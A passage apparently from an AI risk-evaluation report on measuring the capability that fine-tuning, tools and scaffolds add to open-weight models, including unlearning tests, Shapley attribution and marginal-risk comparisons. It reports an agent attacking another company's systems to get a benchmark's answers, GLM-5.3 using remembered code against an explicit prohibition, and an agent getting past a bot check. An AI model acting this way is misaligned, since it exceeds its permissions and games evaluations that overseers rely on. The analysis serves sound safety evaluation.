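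It is also unclear how the amount of fine-tuning needed for relearning changes with model size. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, found that larger language models needed less fine-tuning to recover, as a share of their pretraining. Maiwald and colleagues found the opposite in protein models. The results might differ because Maiwald and colleagues gave every model the same amount of pretraining data, while Rathi and Radford gave larger models more. Neither study tested models above 3 billion parameters, so their results are weak evidence about the models developers release today.

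### Testing on facts left out of the fine-tuning

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, point out that relearning time has no natural baseline. If an unlearned model recovers after 500 steps, an evaluator can't tell whether training exposed knowledge the model still had or taught it again. Few models have a counterpart trained without the hazardous data for comparison, so they designed a test that doesn't need one.

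Researchers start with a set of facts that the model should have forgotten and randomly divide it into two groups. They retrain the model on one group and test it on the other. The facts must be independent, so that knowing some of them doesn't help with the rest. For example, learning when several other organisations were founded doesn't reveal whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If the model gets better at the held-out facts, the information must still have been in its weights, because the retraining didn't supply it.

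Deeb and Roger tried this on three unlearning methods, mainly with Llama 3 8B. Their questions covered the years of historical events, general academic subjects and a version of WMDP without overlapping questions. In each case they retrained the model on 628 facts and tested it on 157 others. They reported a recovery rate:

Recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model on held-out facts after retraining / accuracy of the original model on held-out facts after the same retraining

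For knowledge from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method, so most of the supposedly forgotten information was still in the model. The rate somewhat overstates recovery because it includes correct guesses. If the original model gets 80% of four-option questions right, a model that guesses at random has a recovery rate of 31%. A rate of 88% would then mean an accuracy of about 70%, which restores 83% of the original model's lead over guessing.

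To check that the facts were independent, the researchers invented people with random birth years and retrained a model that had never seen them. Its best score on the held-out people was 31.2%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. In a harder test, they trained a model to hide the birth years of particular people while still giving those of others. Its accuracy on the hidden years fell to 35%, and retraining on some of them brought it back to 83%.

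An evaluator could use the same design on a hazardous fine-tuning dataset by training the base model on four fifths of the facts and testing it on the remaining fifth. Suppose accuracy rises from 30% to 60% on the training facts and from 30% to 55% on the held-out facts. About 25 of the 30 points gained on the training facts would then come from elicitation, since the model could not have learned the held-out answers from the training data. If accuracy on the held-out facts stayed at 30%, fine-tuning would probably have taught the model the training facts.

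The second conclusion is weaker than the first. Deeb and Roger warn that each fact could remain hidden in a different part of a model's weights, so uncovering some would not uncover the rest. Two of the unlearning methods had recovery rates below 35% on invented birth years that the researchers had recently taught the model by fine-tuning. Knowledge from fine-tuning may be easier to erase than knowledge from pretraining, so tests on recently taught facts can make an unlearning method look more effective than it is.

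The test also works only for knowledge that an evaluator can split into independent pieces. Practising some programming problems helps with others, so an improvement on held-out problems could reflect either old ability or new learning. The same problem applies to many hacking and laboratory skills.

### When a filtered model is a poor control

A filtered model may have learned some of the hazardous material anyway. According to Shilov and colleagues, the classifier in *Deep Ignorance* catches 98% of hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flags are hazardous. If the original data contained 100,000 hazardous documents, the classifier would miss 2,000. Shilov and colleagues found that even a few missed documents quickly weakened filtering when they tried to keep a model from learning Spanish. Rathi and Radford similarly note that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up basic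 French from scattered phrases in English documents. They suggest that very capable models might learn dangerous skills from the few examples a filter misses, which would make filtering less effective at large scale.

Some filters remove only part of a subject, either by design, as with gpt-oss's halved biology datasets, or because they work imperfectly. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) report in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* that Anthropic's filtering reduced a model's accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities by 33% relative to chance. On a four-option test, that would lower a score of 55% to about 45%. Such a model still has two thirds of its measured knowledge, which fine-tuning could elicit without teaching the model anything new.

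Removing too much data causes the opposite error. At 44% precision, more than half of the removed documents are harmless, and many are probably about ordinary biology. The filtered model may then need to learn background knowledge as well as the hazardous facts, in which case the amount of fine-tuning it needs would overestimate the amount needed for the hazardous facts alone.

A model can also infer missing knowledge from related material. Wei and colleagues fine-tuned Evo 2 on viruses from one genus, leaving out a single species. Within 50 steps, or 0.72 processor-hours, the model predicted the missing species as well as it predicted harmless DNA from its original training data. This resembles the held-out-fact test, but the species are so closely related that the improvement doesn't show Evo 2 had already learned the missing one. When the researchers left out a whole genus, 1,000 steps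 of training on its relatives reduced the model's uncertainty by about 20% in one virus family, but 2,000 steps made no significant difference in another. To distinguish new learning from existing knowledge, an evaluator should therefore hold out material only distantly related to the fine-tuning data.

General skill can make up for missing facts too. *Deep Ignorance* searched for changes to the models' internal states that would produce correct answers. These changes worked surprisingly well on multiple-choice questions but not on the cloze version, and the paper suggests that the models may have found general tricks for choosing among options. If a control can score well without the knowledge, it will seem to have learned more from the fine-tuning data than it did, so cloze questions are the safer choice.

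Maiwald and colleagues measured a similar effect by fine-tuning their largest filtered model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins only. Its average correlation on viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214, closing 63% of the gap to the unfiltered model's original score. But the unfiltered model also improved with the same training, so the gap between the two models shrank only from about 0.12 to 0.09. Most of the apparent recovery was a general improvement in predicting mutation effects. An evaluator who fine-tuned only the filtered model would have mistaken that improvement for restored viral knowledge.

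Most released models have no counterpart pretrained without the hazardous data, and pretraining one would cost far more than the fine-tune under investigation. O'Brien and colleagues have published their filtered and unfiltered models, so an evaluator can instead train both on a suspect biology dataset and compare their gains on cloze questions. Even if the filtered model learns the answers from the dataset, a larger base model may already have known them, so the evaluator would have to test that model with held-out facts.

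## Tools, scaffolding and the division of credit

Filtered models can answer questions about biology they never learned if the prompt contains the relevant text. A search engine or a terminal can likewise give any model information and abilities that its weights lack, so a complete system's score is poor evidence of what a fine-tune added. The S0 to S4 ladder separates the fine-tune's contribution from that of the tools by adding tools last. If the evaluator added them first, the same fine-tune could appear to contribute several times as much.

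### Testing both models with and without tools

To measure how much fine-tuning and tools each contribute, an evaluator tests the base model and the fine-tuned model, each with and without tools. In the example below, which uses invented scores, the base model is a refusal-free version of the model the fine-tuner started from, and "tools" includes scaffolding. All four tests use the same tasks, grader and number of attempts.

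| | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10% | 15% |
| Fine-tuned model | 20% | 60% |

The complete system scores 50 points higher than the base model alone. An evaluator who had tested only those two systems could not tell how much of the gain to credit to the fine-tune and how much to the tools. If the base model with tools had also scored 60%, the fine-tune would have added nothing for anyone who had the tools. If the base model with tools had scored only 10%, the tools would have been useless without the fine-tune.

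Even with scores for the base model alone, with the fine-tune, with tools, and with both, the division of credit depends on which is added first. Adding the fine-tune first raises the score from 10% to 20%, and the tools then raise it to 60%, so the fine-tune gets 10 points and the tools get 40. Adding the tools first raises the score from 10% to 15%, and the fine-tune then raises it to 60%, so the tools get 5 points and the fine-tune gets 45. Both calculations are correct, because the fine-tune adds 10 points for someone without tools and 45 points for someone who already has them.

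The difference between 10 and 45 is the *interaction*, the part of the gain that appears only when the fine-tune and the tools are combined:

Interaction = 60 − 20 − 15 + 10 = 35 points

With no interaction, the complete system would have scored 25%. A positive interaction could arise if fine-tuning taught the model to plan a long attack that it cannot carry out without a terminal. The interaction could also be negative if fine-tuning taught the model facts that the base model can look up online, in which case the complete system may score little more than either part does alone.

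The interaction is hard to estimate with precision because it combines the errors in four scores. If each test used a different sample of 100 questions, the 95% interval for the 35 points would run from about 20 to 50. With samples of that size, an interaction of 10 points could be due to chance.

### Averaging over the orders

The *Shapley value*, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing the winnings of a coalition, removes the dependence on order by averaging. For every possible order, the evaluator records how much the score changes when a part joins the ones already in place, then takes the mean:

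Fine-tune: (10 + 45) / 2 = 27.5 points

Tools: (40 + 5) / 2 = 22.5 points

The two values add up to the full 50 points. With two parts, each part's value is the gain it produces alone plus half of the interaction, so the fine-tune's value is 10 + 17.5 = 27.5 points.

The average doesn't show how much the parts depend on each other. Suppose that in another system the fine-tune alone scored 37.5%, the tools alone scored 32.5%, and the other two scores stayed the same. The Shapley values would again be 27.5 and 22.5, but there would be no interaction between the parts. Without tools, this second system would score 37.5%, while the first would score 20%. A company deciding whether to restrict tool access would need to know which system it had, so evaluators should publish all four scores alongside the Shapley values.

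Testing every combination of *n* parts that can each be on or off takes 2^*n* tests. Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, tested all 32 combinations of five common scaffold parts: tool use, planning, memory, structured reasoning and self-reflection. On HotpotQA, a test that requires combining facts from several documents, Llama 3.1 8B scored lower with all five parts (0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1) than with tool use alone (0.23), averaged over ten runs.

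The Shapley values were 0.177 for tool use, 0.028 for structured reasoning, 0.004 for reflection, −0.016 for memory and −0.029 for planning. They sum to 0.164, so tool use's share of the total gain was 108%. Liu also gives its share as 70%, using the sum of the five absolute values as the total. Both percentages are correct, but a reader who saw only one of them could easily misunderstand it.

The value of a part also depended on the model. In single runs, adding reflection to tool use lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's score from 0.284 to 0.212 and raised the 70-billion-parameter version's from 0.369 to 0.441. Fine-tuning could plausibly also change a part's value, so an evaluator should not assume that tools add as much to the fine-tuned model as to the base model.

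### When the system has to pass a threshold

A developer's safety policy may depend on whether a system reaches a certain score, rather than on how many points it gained. Suppose the threshold is 50%, and the system reaches it only with both the fine-tune and the tools. Courts often ask whether a harm would have happened "but for" someone's action, and an evaluator can ask the same about each part. The system would have missed the threshold without either one, so this test gives the fine-tune and the tools 100% of the credit each. The shares add up to 200%, or 300% if three parts are necessary.

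A low threshold causes the opposite problem. If it is 12%, either part alone is enough to reach it, so removing just one changes nothing. Both parts therefore get 0% of the credit, even though the base model would have failed without them. The table applies both methods to the same four scores.

| Threshold | What passes | "But for" shares (fine-tune, tools) | Shapley shares (fine-tune, tools) |
|---|---|---|---|
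| 12% | Either part alone, or both | 0%, 0% | 50%, 50% |
| 18% | The fine-tune alone, or both | 100%, 0% | 100%, 0% |
| 50% | Only both together | 100%, 100% | 50%, 50% |

The Shapley shares always add up to 100%, but they are the same at the 12% and 50% thresholds, even though withholding either the fine-tune or the tools keeps the system below 50%, while keeping it below 12% requires withholding both. The split at 50% would also still be equal if the fine-tune alone scored 49% and the tools alone scored 11%, because the shares depend only on which combinations reach the threshold.

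The four scores still support clear causal claims. The system reached the 50% threshold only when it had both parts. The scores also show the effect of removing either part, which is usually what a developer or regulator needs to know.

Knowing what was already available can help identify what changed the outcome on a particular occasion. If the tools were freely available when the fine-tuner published the weights, publication raised the best available system's score from 15% to 60%, so the fine-tune made the difference. If the weights had been public for a year when someone released the tools, the tools made the difference by raising the score from 20% to 60%. Legal responsibility may also depend on what people could have foreseen. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) cites legal research suggesting that US liability law may require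 developers to consider foreseeable modifications of their models. Its experiments excluded help from stronger models or outside knowledge, partly because it would be unclear whether the risk came from the model or from the help.

### How much scaffolding adds

Researchers were already trying to compare such gains before today's agents existed. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reviewed tools, prompting methods, scaffolds, ways of choosing among several solutions, and better fine-tuning data. Ten points on a mathematics test and ten points on a knowledge test are not the same achievement, so they converted each improvement into a *compute-equivalent gain*:

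Compute-equivalent gain = *C*′ / *C*

Here *C* is the amount of compute used to train the model, and *C*′ is the amount that would have been needed to reach the improved score through more training alone. A gain of 5 means that the improvement raised the score on that test as much as training with five times the compute would have.

Most of the methods Davidson and colleagues studied had a gain above 5, and some were above 20. Asking a model to think step by step had a gain above 9 on many tests. An agent scaffold had a gain above 10 on a programming test, although it made the model about 80 times as expensive to run. When a method required fine-tuning, this typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. Davidson and colleagues took their data from other people's papers and describe the individual estimates as uncertain. They also warn that gains may depend on the size of the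 model, and that it is unclear how much several methods would add when combined.

Toolformer shows why a single number for a tool's contribution can mislead. Its developers fine-tuned a 6.7-billion-parameter model to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, and it beat GPT-3, which had about 20 times as much training compute, on several tests. The gain, equivalent to more than a 20-fold increase in training compute, comes from the fine-tuning and the tools together, because the model would not have used the tools without the fine-tuning.

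#### A small budget for hacking

Wei and colleagues measured how much an attacker could improve a hacking agent with 8 hours on one H100 processor, which cost less than $36. The agent combined an open-weight coding model with 32 billion parameters and an existing scaffold for capture-the-flag exercises. It initially solved 58% of 36 test challenges from a high-school competition, with one attempt at each. The best method raised this to above 81%, a relative increase of more than 40%.

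The researchers tried repeated attempts, longer attempts, automatic changes to the agent's workflow, and prompts that the model rewrote after each failure. Rewriting the prompt worked best within the budget. It added only one step per attempt and produced solutions faster than repeating the same prompt.

They also fine-tuned the model on 33 of its own successful solutions to other challenges. After five passes through this data, it did better than the original on the test challenges at every number of attempts they reported. After ten passes, its attempts had become more alike, and it did worse when given many of them. The value of fine-tuning therefore depended on how the evaluator ran the model, specifically on how many attempts it allowed.

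The 40% figure compares success over many attempts with success on a single attempt, so part of the gain comes from counting success more generously. Whether an attacker benefits from extra attempts depends on the target, because repeated failures on a live system may lock the account. For such targets, the researchers counted only single attempts, which left less room for improvement on a small budget. They also compared the methods mostly one at a time, so the gains cannot simply be added together.

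#### Comparisons between scaffolds

The benefit of an elaborate scaffold over a simple one may have shrunk since then. According to the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the best agents on the programming benchmark SWE-bench had their largest lead over models with a minimal scaffold in late 2024, when better scaffolding raised the average success rate by almost 40%. The gap had begun to narrow in later results. AISI cautions that this could reflect the benchmark becoming too easy or a delay in building scaffolds for new models.

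METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found that two products built for particular models did no better than METR's general scaffolds. METR estimated the length of task, in human working time, that each model could complete half of the time. With Anthropic's Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat a simple loop of acting and reading the result in 50.7% of samples when METR resampled its results. With OpenAI's GPT-5, Codex beat a more complex METR scaffold in only 14.5% of samples. Neither difference was statistically significant, and METR notes that companies design these products mainly for use with a human who checks in, while its tests ran without one.

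Other comparisons found differences ranging from negligible to enormous. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* and *MedicalHarness* both divided the variance in their results among possible causes:

| Cause | Programming, 642 tasks | Medical tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Task | 32% | not separated |
| Model | 2.7% | 58% |
| Scaffold | 0.3% | 12% |
| Interaction of model and scaffold | not separated | 12% |
| Variation between runs | not separated | 18% |

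Only *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) counted the large differences between tasks in its total variance, so its percentage for the scaffold can't be compared directly with the one in *MedicalHarness* (2026), which is forty times as large. The scaffold explained about a ninth as much variance as the model did in programming, and about a fifth as much in medicine. These ratios also depend on which models the researchers chose. Differences between three open-weight models of similar ability explain little variance, and adding a very weak model would make the scaffold look less important without changing its effect.

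A poorly matched scaffold can lower a model's score far more. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that, on a public leaderboard, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in a scaffold built for software tasks and 34% in a general-purpose one. GPT-5's score fell from 46% to 12%.

All of these studies compare one scaffold with another. The gain from having a scaffold at all could still be large even if two good scaffolds perform similarly, because a model without a terminal cannot run code or test an exploit. To measure what the tools contributed, the evaluator still needs to test the model without them.

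#### Longer runs

The number of tokens an agent may use can matter more than the choice of scaffold. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, agents solved about 8% of the institute's narrow cybersecurity tasks only after using at least 10 million tokens. When the limit was raised from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the longest cyber tasks that the best models could complete 80% of the time went from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours.

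Newer models gained more from a higher token limit than older ones. If fine-tuning has a similar effect, a low limit would hide most of its contribution. An evaluator can check by plotting the base and fine-tuned models' scores against the number of tokens, raising the limit until both curves level off. AISI found that more tokens helped most when an agent could test its own work, for example by running code. On a health benchmark, every model's score levelled off within the usual limit.

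### Scaffolds that suit one model better than the other

Even when both models use the same scaffold, it may suit one of them much better. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Right Fit*, ran five models in four scaffolds, along with two products that companies had built for their own models. Of 63 difficult command-line tasks, Claude Opus 5 solved more than GPT-6 Astra in the OpenHands scaffold (36 to 31) but fewer in another called Pi (19 to 38).

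Some of the causes had little to do with whether the model understood the task. Pi sets no default time limit on commands, so a command that hangs can block the agent until the whole task times out, though GPT-6 Astra usually set its own limits. OpenHands stops an agent that repeats the same failing action. This ended 55 runs, 48 of them by Moonshot's Kimi K3, which kept leaving out a required part of an editing command.

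Li and colleagues counted one run per task and did not measure how much results varied between runs. The gap between Claude and GPT changed by 38 points from OpenHands to Pi, which is about three standard errors if the scores are independent. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the reversal, though these two scaffolds were the most extreme pair on that test.

Fine-tuning can create this kind of mismatch. In *Polar*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained four versions of one small model, Qwen3.5-4B, each in a different scaffold, using reinforcement learning on 293 programming tasks. They then tested each version in the scaffold it was trained in.

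| Scaffold | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 3.8% | 26.4% | 22.6 points |
| Claude Code | 29.8% | 34.6% | 4.8 points |
| Qwen Code | 34.6% | 35.2% | 0.6 points |
| Pi | 34.2% | 40.4% | 6.2 points |

Fine-tuning raised the model's score in Codex sevenfold, a gain of 22.6 points. Xu and colleagues attribute this large gain to Codex's unfamiliar way of calling tools and submitting work, so most of it probably came from learning to operate the scaffold. Even before training, the model scored higher in each of the other three scaffolds than it did in Codex after training. Its best score across the four scaffolds rose by 5.8 points, so an evaluator who used only Codex would overestimate how much capability fine-tuning added.

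The same error can occur when someone fine-tunes a model for hacking and publishes it with its own scaffold. If the evaluator runs the base model in that scaffold, the base model could score lower because the commands are unfamiliar, and the evaluator would then credit the fine-tuning with hacking skills that the base model already had.

A gain from fine-tuning can also disappear when the scaffold is removed. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) tested programming models that their developers had fine-tuned to work as agents. The fine-tuned models outperformed the original model inside the agent scaffold, but the 32-billion-parameter version did not outperform it without the scaffold. That version scored 66.6% without the scaffold and 39.6% when limited to ten steps inside it, and it needed 75 steps to get close to 66.6%.

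Switching to a different scaffold can put the fine-tuned model at a disadvantage instead. *DCAS* (2026) tested four fine-tuned programming models and the models they came from in four scaffolds. Every fine-tuned model got worse in at least one scaffold it had not trained on, and the original models' scores varied less. In some cases, the fine-tuned model could not run at all until the researchers worked around a mismatch in text-length limits. Training on a mixture of formats did not prevent the problem. However, DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) that its model's abilities carried over well to scaffolds with different prompts and tools. The company says this is consistent with its varied training data, but it did not train a second version on narrower data for comparison.

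An evaluator can test a fine-tuned model without tools either by removing the tools from a model trained with them or by training a new version without tools. The two models can differ greatly. In experiments on simulated household tasks, *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents* (2026) found that a more informative scaffold helped most when it was in place during training. Adding it afterwards recovered little of the benefit. The order in which developers train a model and add its scaffold therefore changes the model itself, whereas Shapley values treat order as affecting only how credit is divided. For a published fine-tune, it makes sense to keep the weights fixed, remove the tools, and state that the result does not show what training without tools would have produced.

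To distinguish skill with a particular scaffold from a broader gain in capability, the evaluator can use practice tasks to choose the best scaffold for each model, then run both models in both scaffolds on the final test. If the fine-tuned model leads only in the scaffold it trained in, its lead probably comes from having learned to use that scaffold. A lead in both scaffolds is better evidence of a broader gain.

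A scaffold can also affect whether a model continues after it stops. In one task that Li and colleagues describe, GPT-6 Astra reached a check meant to block bots and prompted the user to complete it. Two scaffolds ended the run there. A third automatically told the model to continue, and the model then got past the check and finished the task. The evaluator should therefore count refusals and early stops in all four tests. Otherwise, some of the gain credited to tools may come from a message that overrode the model's decision to stop.

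### When an agent obtains the answer

Tools can also raise a score by letting the agent find the test's answers on a website or in a file in the test environment. PentesterLab (2026) describes an OpenAI agent that attacked another company's systems to get a benchmark's answers instead of solving its tasks. The scaffold itself can also leak answers. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) cites a finding that one official scaffold for τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, loads worked examples that overlap with the test questions.

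Leaks of this kind can look like an interaction. Suppose 20 of the complete system's 60 points came from solutions it found online, and the base model could not find them. Without the leak, the complete system would have scored 40%, the interaction would have fallen from 35 points to 15, and the fine-tune's Shapley value from 27.5 to 17.5. The fine-tune may have taught the model to search well, but it would not have taught the model to solve those tasks.

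Some web searching is legitimate in an evaluation. Real attackers can look up a published method for exploiting a known flaw, so an evaluator who blocks all web access may underestimate them. But a write-up of the exact test challenge gives the model help that an attacker would not have against a new target. The evaluator can allow general reference material and block pages that discuss the test, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss.

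Blocking the web does not remove memorised answers. Irregular ran into this problem in October 2026, when it tested whether GLM-5.3 could find vulnerabilities that Irregular had inserted into open-source code. A model that remembers the original code can compare it with the altered version and look for the change. According to Pogorelec, code that GLM-5.3 reconstructed from memory contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined.

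That does not mean the model would have failed 80% of those runs without its memory. In some, the remembered code provided an early clue, but in others it only supported a conclusion the model had already reached. To find out how many successes depended on memory, Irregular would have to repeat the tests with code the model could not have seen.

Z.ai turned off web tools when it ran GLM-5.3 on CyberGym with Claude Code as the scaffold. This would not have kept the model from remembering CyberGym's code if it had seen that code during training. In separate tests, Irregular explicitly prohibited GLM-5.3 from writing out remembered code, but the model repeatedly did so anyway and used the code to reach correct answers.

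Memorised answers affect the division of credit differently from answers found through tools. If the base model saw the code during pretraining, memory can raise all four scores, and some of its effect cancels out when the evaluator subtracts one score from another. If the code was in the fine-tuning data, only the fine-tuned model benefits, and its gain appears to come from learning how to find vulnerabilities when it partly comes from remembering one set of programs. Tools may increase the effect of memory, for example if a terminal lets the model compare the remembered code with the altered file line by line.

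An evaluator can measure the problem by repeating all four tests on private or newly written code of similar difficulty. If the complete system's score falls from 60% to 35% and the other three scores hardly change, most of the apparent interaction came from familiar material. To measure leaks through tools, the evaluator can record every page and file the agent opens, then rerun the affected tasks with those sources blocked. Counting all the affected successes as failures could understate the agent's ability, because it might have solved some of the tasks anyway.

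## From a higher score to added risk

The ladder of scores compares a fine-tuned model with its own base. To judge risk, an evaluator also needs to compare the fine-tuned model with the other resources available to someone who wants to cause harm, such as another open-weight model, a closed model, a search engine, a textbook, or several of these together. The fine-tune adds risk only if it lets that person do more than these alternatives already allow.

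The two comparisons can lead to opposite conclusions. In the ladder, fine-tuning raised a refusal-free model's score from 40% to 46%. If another downloadable model already scores 55% under the same conditions, the 6-point gain is real, but an attacker has little reason to choose the fine-tuned model. Now suppose that fine-tuning only removed the model's refusals, adding no capability, and that no other available model scores above 20%. Publishing the fine-tuned model could still add risk, because some people could not have removed the refusals themselves.

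### The marginal-risk framework

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, define marginal risk as the additional risk of misuse that open models create compared with closed models, older technology such as web search, or another reference point. They propose six steps for assessing it.

An analyst first identifies the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources. The second and third steps are to describe the risk that exists without open models and the defences already in place against it. The fourth is to look for evidence that open models add to the risk. The fifth is to consider how easily defenders could respond to any increase, and the sixth is to set out the uncertainties and assumptions. For a model fine-tuned to find software flaws, the analyst would have to consider the automated tools that hackers already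 use and how quickly software companies could use the same model to find and fix the flaws.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the six steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six of the studies incomplete. They stress that these six are insufficient on their own to demonstrate added risk, though this does not make them wrong. In their own preliminary assessments, they judged the marginal risk low for automated detection of software flaws and considerable for sexual images made without the subject's consent. Fine-tuning contributed to the second risk because people could use it to adapt an open image model to depict a particular person.

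The low rating for software flaws dates from February 2024, long before GLM-5.3 could build complete cyberattacks. Kapoor and colleagues expected such ratings to change as models and defences improved. They also note that the framework doesn't cover unforeseen risks or weigh risks against the benefits of release.

The first step matters because the alternatives depend on the person. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, suggests describing attackers by six attributes, including technical skill, knowledge of the field, money and time. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, argue that people with basic university training in biology may gain more from a model than complete novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. A specialist may mainly gain speed.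 The same 6-point fine-tune can therefore carry a different marginal risk for each group.

### An unequal comparison with rival models

Wallace and colleagues maliciously fine-tuned gpt-oss and gave it the matching tools, but they didn't do this for the rival open-weight models. An attacker could do the same to any of these models, so the researchers acknowledge that they underestimated the rivals' worst case.

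Comparing gpt-oss after malicious fine-tuning with rivals that haven't had it makes gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to them than it was. If a new model reaches 50% after malicious fine-tuning and a rival scores 46% without any, the new model appears to add 4 points. But if the same training would have raised the rival to 53%, releasing the new model adds nothing on this test.

Wallace and colleagues reply that they lacked the capacity to fine-tune every rival, and that most differences in the setup favoured gpt-oss. If a rival still scored higher, it was probably more capable. This is a good defence of their conclusion that the release added little risk, because a fairer comparison would probably have reduced any lead gpt-oss had. It is less helpful for interpreting the leads gpt-oss did have. On TroubleshootingBench, for example, gpt-oss was significantly ahead of its rivals even before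 the malicious fine-tuning, so the fine-tuning can't explain the whole difference. But nobody knows how much of the gap the rivals would have closed if they had been fine-tuned too.

The researchers tried to estimate what browsing could add to a rival model by testing Perplexity Deep Research, a commercial product that appeared to be DeepSeek R1 with browsing. A product built for ordinary research is a weak substitute for a model that an attacker has trained for biology, but testing it was better than assuming that rival models would never have a browser.

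Testing every model as released avoids the unequal treatment, but it can hide differences in how much each model would gain from fine-tuning. Two models that both score 45% at release might reach 50% and 60% after the same training. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares Beam, the company's first open-weight model, with twelve other open models, using the recommended sampling settings for each. On 200 questions about molecular biology, Beam answered 48.5% correctly and ranked eighth of the thirteen. Kimi K3 scored highest, at 59.3%. This is good evidence that the released Beam adds little in this area, but it doesn't directly measure what a fine-tuned Beam would add.

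Equal scores don't guarantee equal risk either. Wallace and colleagues point out that models may differ in how easy they are to run or fine-tune. In tests by UK AISI, a long simulated cyberattack cost roughly $85 to run with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2. On the same budget, an attacker could make nearly twice as many attempts with GLM-5.2. A release could therefore match the best available score and still make attacks more likely.

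### Small steps and absolute risk

Even a fair comparison with rivals can fail if every developer relies on it. Suppose a rule permits any release that scores no more than 5 points above the best open-weight model. Every two months, some developer publishes a model that beats the previous best by 4 points. Each release complies with the rule, but after twenty months the best open-weight model scores 40 points higher than at the start, and the rule never required anyone to decide whether a 40-point increase was acceptable.

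Wallace and colleagues warn about this possibility and recommend that developers also consider *absolute risk*, meaning the total danger from a model, whatever else is available. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls the problem a "boiling frog" scenario and argues that companies or regulators must first set a stable limit on tolerable risk. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), companies don't share a common baseline, and many compare their models with those of competitors. If each company uses the others' latest releases as its baseline, they can together raise that baseline without any of them appearing to add much risk.

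Fifteen months after OpenAI compared gpt-oss with its rivals, Reflection AI compared Beam with a set of models that included gpt-oss. It rated Beam's effect as "Limited" in all four of its severe-risk categories, meaning no material expansion of the threat compared with similar open-weight models. Any risk that gpt-oss had added was by then part of the baseline. This mattered little for Beam, since the set also included stronger models, but gpt-oss's added risk would have been part of the baseline even if gpt-oss had been the strongest.

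*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls it a "slippery slope" to make open-weight releases depend on comparisons with earlier ones. It also notes that a company can withdraw a closed model but not published weights. An open-weight model that adds no risk beyond a closed rival at release may therefore add a lot a year later, if the closed model has been withdrawn or its safeguards have improved.

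There is also a strong case for judging models by marginal risk. If attackers can already download an equally capable model, withholding another one deprives everyone else of its benefits without making attackers less capable. An absolute limit alone would forbid every new model above it, even after several others had passed it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that a model which only replicates cheap and accessible capabilities adds minimal risk. It recommends the most intensive testing for open releases that exceed the closed frontier and lighter measures for those well below it. The 2025 safety report likewise describes marginal risk as a way to keep restrictions proportionate, and notes that better defences could keep marginal risk low even as models improve.

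However, a position below the frontier doesn't stay reassuring for long. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was only 4 to 7 months behind the closed frontier in UK AISI's cybersecurity tests, whereas open-weight models released between January and September 2025 had trailed by 6 to 10 months. CAISI (2026) found a similar gap in overall capabilities, with GLM-5.2 matching a closed model from December 2025. UK AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so the true gap may be slightly smaller.

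An ability that only closed models had in February was thus available for download in June. UK AISI describes the gap as time for defenders to prepare by using the strongest closed models before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. A developer that compares its model only with the best current closed models could call it well behind and still publish a model that would have been the most capable half a year earlier.

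Marginal risk is useful for judging what one release changes, and an absolute limit for judging when the whole series has gone too far. Developers could apply both by comparing each model with the best current alternatives and with a reference model that stays the same for several years. In the invented series, the tenth release would be 4 points above its closest rival and 40 above the fixed reference. If other open-weight models have already passed the limit, blocking one more may achieve little, and governments would do better to work on defences.

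### From model scores to human uplift

These comparisons still use test scores as a proxy for what people could do with a model. Trials of human uplift measure this more directly.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. For eight weeks, the participants worked alone on five laboratory tasks that model parts of a workflow for producing a virus. Both groups could use the internet, and one could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers turned off.

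The main outcome was whether people completed the three core tasks. Only 4 of the 77 people with models (5.2%) and 5 of the 76 without them (6.6%) did so, a difference that could easily be chance. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial assuming that about 40% would succeed with models and 19% without. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

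The intermediate results were more favourable to the models. The group with models had a larger share of participants reach the step in 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. After seeing the results, the researchers combined data from all five tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Modest help is therefore the most likely explanation, but the trial doesn't rule out no effect or a doubling of the chance of success.

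A second study found much larger gains on work done entirely at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested two groups of novices on eight sets of biology tasks. Ten people without a science background answered questions, alternating between access to models and access to only the internet. Another 47 with scientific and programming backgrounds typically did one long task each, with or without models. Access to models raised overall accuracy from about 5% to over 17%.

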